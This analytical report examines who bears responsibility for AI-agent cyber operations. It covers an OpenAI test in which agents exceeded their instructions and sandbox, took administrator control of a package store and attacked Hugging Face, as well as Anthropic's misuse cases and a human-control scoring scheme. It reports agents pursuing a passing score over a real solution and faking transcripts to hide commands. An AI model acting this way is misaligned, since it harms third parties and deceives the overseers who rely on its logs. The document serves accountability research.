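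The agents broke clear limits. They were instructed to use only the intended flaw and warned that any other approach would fail, and technical controls were meant to keep them off the internet. In their reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but over 90% of the 533 that had already been on the board for several hours joined it anyway. One agent refused to take part and described the activity as malicious, according to a passage quoted in a reader's comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* on LessWrong.

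OpenAI could have stopped the agents throughout, but it didn't know that they were attacking Hugging Face. Its earlier decisions look worse:

- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an earlier run of the same test, in which agents were using the package store as a message board and as a route into the network. The staff on call advised that stopping the run was not necessary.
- On 5 July, after the store had failed under the load, OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator control of it and shut it down.
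- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed the tests with a new store and some fixes. The leaders responsible for handling incidents had not grasped the significance of the messages.
- On 13 July, Hugging Face cut the agents off. OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers a week later and then stopped the tests.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. An investigator could treat the decision of 27 June as evidence of carelessness, but should not treat it as a decision to attack Hugging Face, because the attack happened two weeks later in different runs.

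The agents clearly failed the tracking test. OpenAI had told them it wanted them to use one flaw, and they spent days working around that wish. OpenAI describes the attack as a by-product of the models' attempts to solve their assigned test. Its accompanying blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), calls the actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The blog post's description fits the evidence better, because many of these agents had concluded that their tasks were impossible and were pursuing a passing score instead of a solution. The attack was outside OpenAI's wishes whether one calls that a new aim or a new means.

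OpenAI still has to answer for what happened, even though the attack was not its decision. The company was both the user and the provider. It had trained the research model to be highly persistent, ran the test with some safeguards switched off, and resumed the tests after the first compromise.

An investigator could find with high confidence that no human directed the intrusion, because there is positive evidence for that finding. The instructions excluded what the agents did, the transcripts show how the agents arrived at their target, and OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day it linked its agents to the attack. A suspect who can point only to a lack of approvals has much weaker evidence. In the extortion case, for instance, the model disobeyed no instruction, and there is no sign that the criminal tried to put anything right.

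The main unknown is how training produced this behaviour, which was outside the scope of the independent investigation. The answer might change how much blame OpenAI deserves, but it is unlikely to reveal that somebody ordered the attack.

### Newer cases of misuse

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic arranges the hacking cases by how independently the model worked. In some, people used the model as an assistant to write malicious software. In others, the model carried out attacks while a person made each targeting decision. In the most autonomous cases, groups of agents attacked several victims at once for hours or days with little supervision.

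Anthropic adds that people kept the decisions that mattered most to them, including the choice of targets, the ways of making money and the review of results. Most of the cases fit this description. In one, a French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media outlets and related organisations, and got into at least 14 of 42 targets. Agents did much of the work, but a person set the political pattern of the target list.

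Sometimes a person chose only a class of victim. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group often gave the model a general goal, such as finding valuable data with a stolen credential, without understanding the network the model was working in. One of them broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The attacker may not have known the customers' names, but attacked the company to get customers' data, so the decision covered whoever those customers turned out to be.

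A group's overall level of autonomy can also mislead. Anthropic places the Russian espionage group GTG-20006 at two points in its range. A person made each targeting decision when the model ran commands inside victims' networks, but scheduled jobs renewed stolen access and collected files from victims' cloud storage without human involvement. Operators in a Chinese-speaking group used automated workflows against organisations around the world but did hands-on work only against victims in China. For both groups, an investigator would need to make a separate finding for each victim and each kind of step.

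The scheduled jobs are a good test of whether an earlier decision covers a later step. If a person set up a job to copy one official's files every night, their decision covers the thirtieth night's copying as much as the first, even if they had forgotten about the job by then. If the stolen account later passed to somebody else, the decision would not cover copying the new holder's files, because it was about the official.

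Two of the influence operations in the report provide better evidence of human direction than most of the hacking cases. In one, tied to Russian state media, the model marked some claims as unverified. The user read the warning, decided to mislead people, and told the model to present the claims as confirmed. In the other, the user asked the model to name real people in the Central African Republic as militants so that security forces would act against them. The model refused, but the request is still a clear record of what the user wanted. Investigators should ask providers for refused requests as well as completed ones.

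None of these cases resembles the Hugging Face intrusion, but this is weak evidence of how common such intrusions are. Anthropic was looking for people who misuse its models, so its report would probably not include an honest user whose agent went astray.

### A score for human control

Nayak and colleagues also applied their weighted score for human control to real operations. The table shows how they mark its five measures.

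| Measure | Weight | Scores 0 if | Scores 1 if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand | 0.25 | nobody documented the system's behaviour beforehand | somebody documented it for all the conditions of use |
| Predict | 0.25 | the state cannot tell what the system will target | it can list the targets in advance |
| Override | 0.30 | nobody can abort the operation | a designated operator can abort at any time |
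| Time | 0.10 | an action is irreversible by the time anyone can see it | there are hours or more in which to react |
| Audit | 0.10 | no log of individual actions survives | an outside body can review the log |

Volt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that kept access to some American infrastructure for at least five years, scores 0.70, 0.65, 0.61, 0.70 and 0.70 on the five measures. Its weighted average is 0.25 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.65 + 0.30 × 0.61 + 0.10 × 0.70 + 0.10 × 0.70, or about 0.66. The other ten operations score between 0.19 and 0.44.

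To set the threshold, Nayak and colleagues imagine a system that only just satisfies humanitarian law and calculate its score in the same way. If the most civilian-looking target has an 85% chance of being civilian, this system needs 0.85 on every measure except override, where it needs about 0.93. All eleven operations score well below its total of 0.875.

A weighted sum lets a strong measure compensate for a weak one. As Nayak and colleagues acknowledge, a system with full marks on four measures and only 0.60 on override would score 0.88 and pass despite failing the override requirement, so they recommend also checking each measure separately. Sahoo's score for military agents avoids this problem because it equals the lowest measure.

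The treatment of missing information is a more serious weakness. Where public reports don't mention a measure, the operation gets the lower mark. This makes it easier to conclude that no operation was under meaningful human control, although Nayak and colleagues say it biases the scores against that finding. The conclusion may still hold, since even the highest score is far below the threshold. When three instances of a language model independently marked the same cases, they gave all eleven operations even lower scores. They also gave a failing score to the paper's hypothetical well-governed system, which had passed on the original marks.

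The paper does not score any of the three operations examined here. Its scope is limited to autonomous systems that a state uses, and it excludes the 2021 Colonial Pipeline attack because the attacker was a criminal. The extortion case and the Hugging Face intrusion would fall outside that scope for similar reasons. The espionage campaign might fall within it, depending on whether permission to break into an organisation counts as human approval of each engagement.

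A rough trial shows the effect of ignoring the limits on scope. The Hugging Face intrusion gets full marks for override and audit, because OpenAI was able to abort its tests and outsiders could review the logs. With zero for everything else, it scores 0.40. The espionage campaign gets full marks for predict and audit, because people listed the targets and Anthropic could review the activity. The other three measures can't be determined from public reports, so they get zero under the rule for missing information, and the total is 0.35. The intrusion would therefore show more human control than the espionage campaign, even though nobody wanted the intrusion and people planned the campaign. A more generous marker might count the operators' power to withhold approval as a full override, which would raise the campaign's score to 0.65.

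The score measures how well an organisation has prepared to govern a system. Only one of its five parts, predict, has much to do with who chose the victims, so the score can't be used to decide who directed an attack. NotPetya, malware that caused about $10 billion of damage in 2017, scores only 0.23, yet American prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers over it. This is consistent with the findings above, in that poor control over the consequences didn't mean that nobody was responsible for the launch.

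Nayak and colleagues would write this into a treaty. A state would be responsible for harm that its system causes within the limits the state authorised, even if no human chose the individual target. It could avoid responsibility only by showing that the system had passed the threshold and that the harm came from an action outside the system's programmed limits, so a high score would help the accused state.

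### What the providers' evidence leaves out

Nearly everything known about these operations comes from the companies whose models carried them out. Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only how people use Claude. The operators of the espionage campaign may have spent weeks discussing targets away from Claude, and none of that would appear in the logs. The estimate that people contributed 10–20% of the effort is therefore probably too low if it is meant to include all human work. In the influence operation in the Central African Republic, Anthropic found reused templates and standing instructions, which suggested that most of the planning happened before anyone prompted the model.

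Providers can also report only the cases they detect. In another study, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for hacking-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026, all of them identified by its own automated systems and investigators. The espionage campaign came to light because the activity was so sustained. A careful criminal who asks the model a few questions a day and does the rest by hand is harder to notice, so autonomous operations may be overrepresented in published cases. Anthropic says the cases in its September report are not typical.

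Companies then choose what to publish, and they have an interest in how the operation is described. A dramatic account of autonomy advertises a model's abilities, and stressing the user's decisions draws attention away from the provider's safeguards. The simulated exhibits in the extortion case may be faithful illustrations, but nobody outside the company can compare them with the originals.

The independent investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion was a real improvement, but the investigators had to work within OpenAI's terms. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company and received about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI limited the period they could examine to 26 June to 13 July, allowed them to print only thirty extracts of the agents' original reasoning, and could remove non-public information from their report. They state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to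 their conclusions. They also say that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting outside investigators influenced some of their editing decisions. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* objected that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR itself has called for investigations with deeper access.

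More access would not have solved every problem, because the agents had interfered with the record. They developed a way to make a transcript show one command while they ran another, and about 7% of the transcripts contained at least one such substitution. All the substitutions the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot, but more skilful ones would have been harder to find. The three investigators also had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. That model had taken part in the attack, and they warn that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing.

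Even an accurate log may point to the wrong person. The French-speaking activist worked for a month using only stolen access keys, so the provider's records would first have led to the keys' owners. Anthropic reports that criminals value stolen keys partly for this reason. An investigator should find out who was using the account before examining what its owner approved. The user's computer may help identify them, and it may also hold notes, messages and payment records that the provider never saw.
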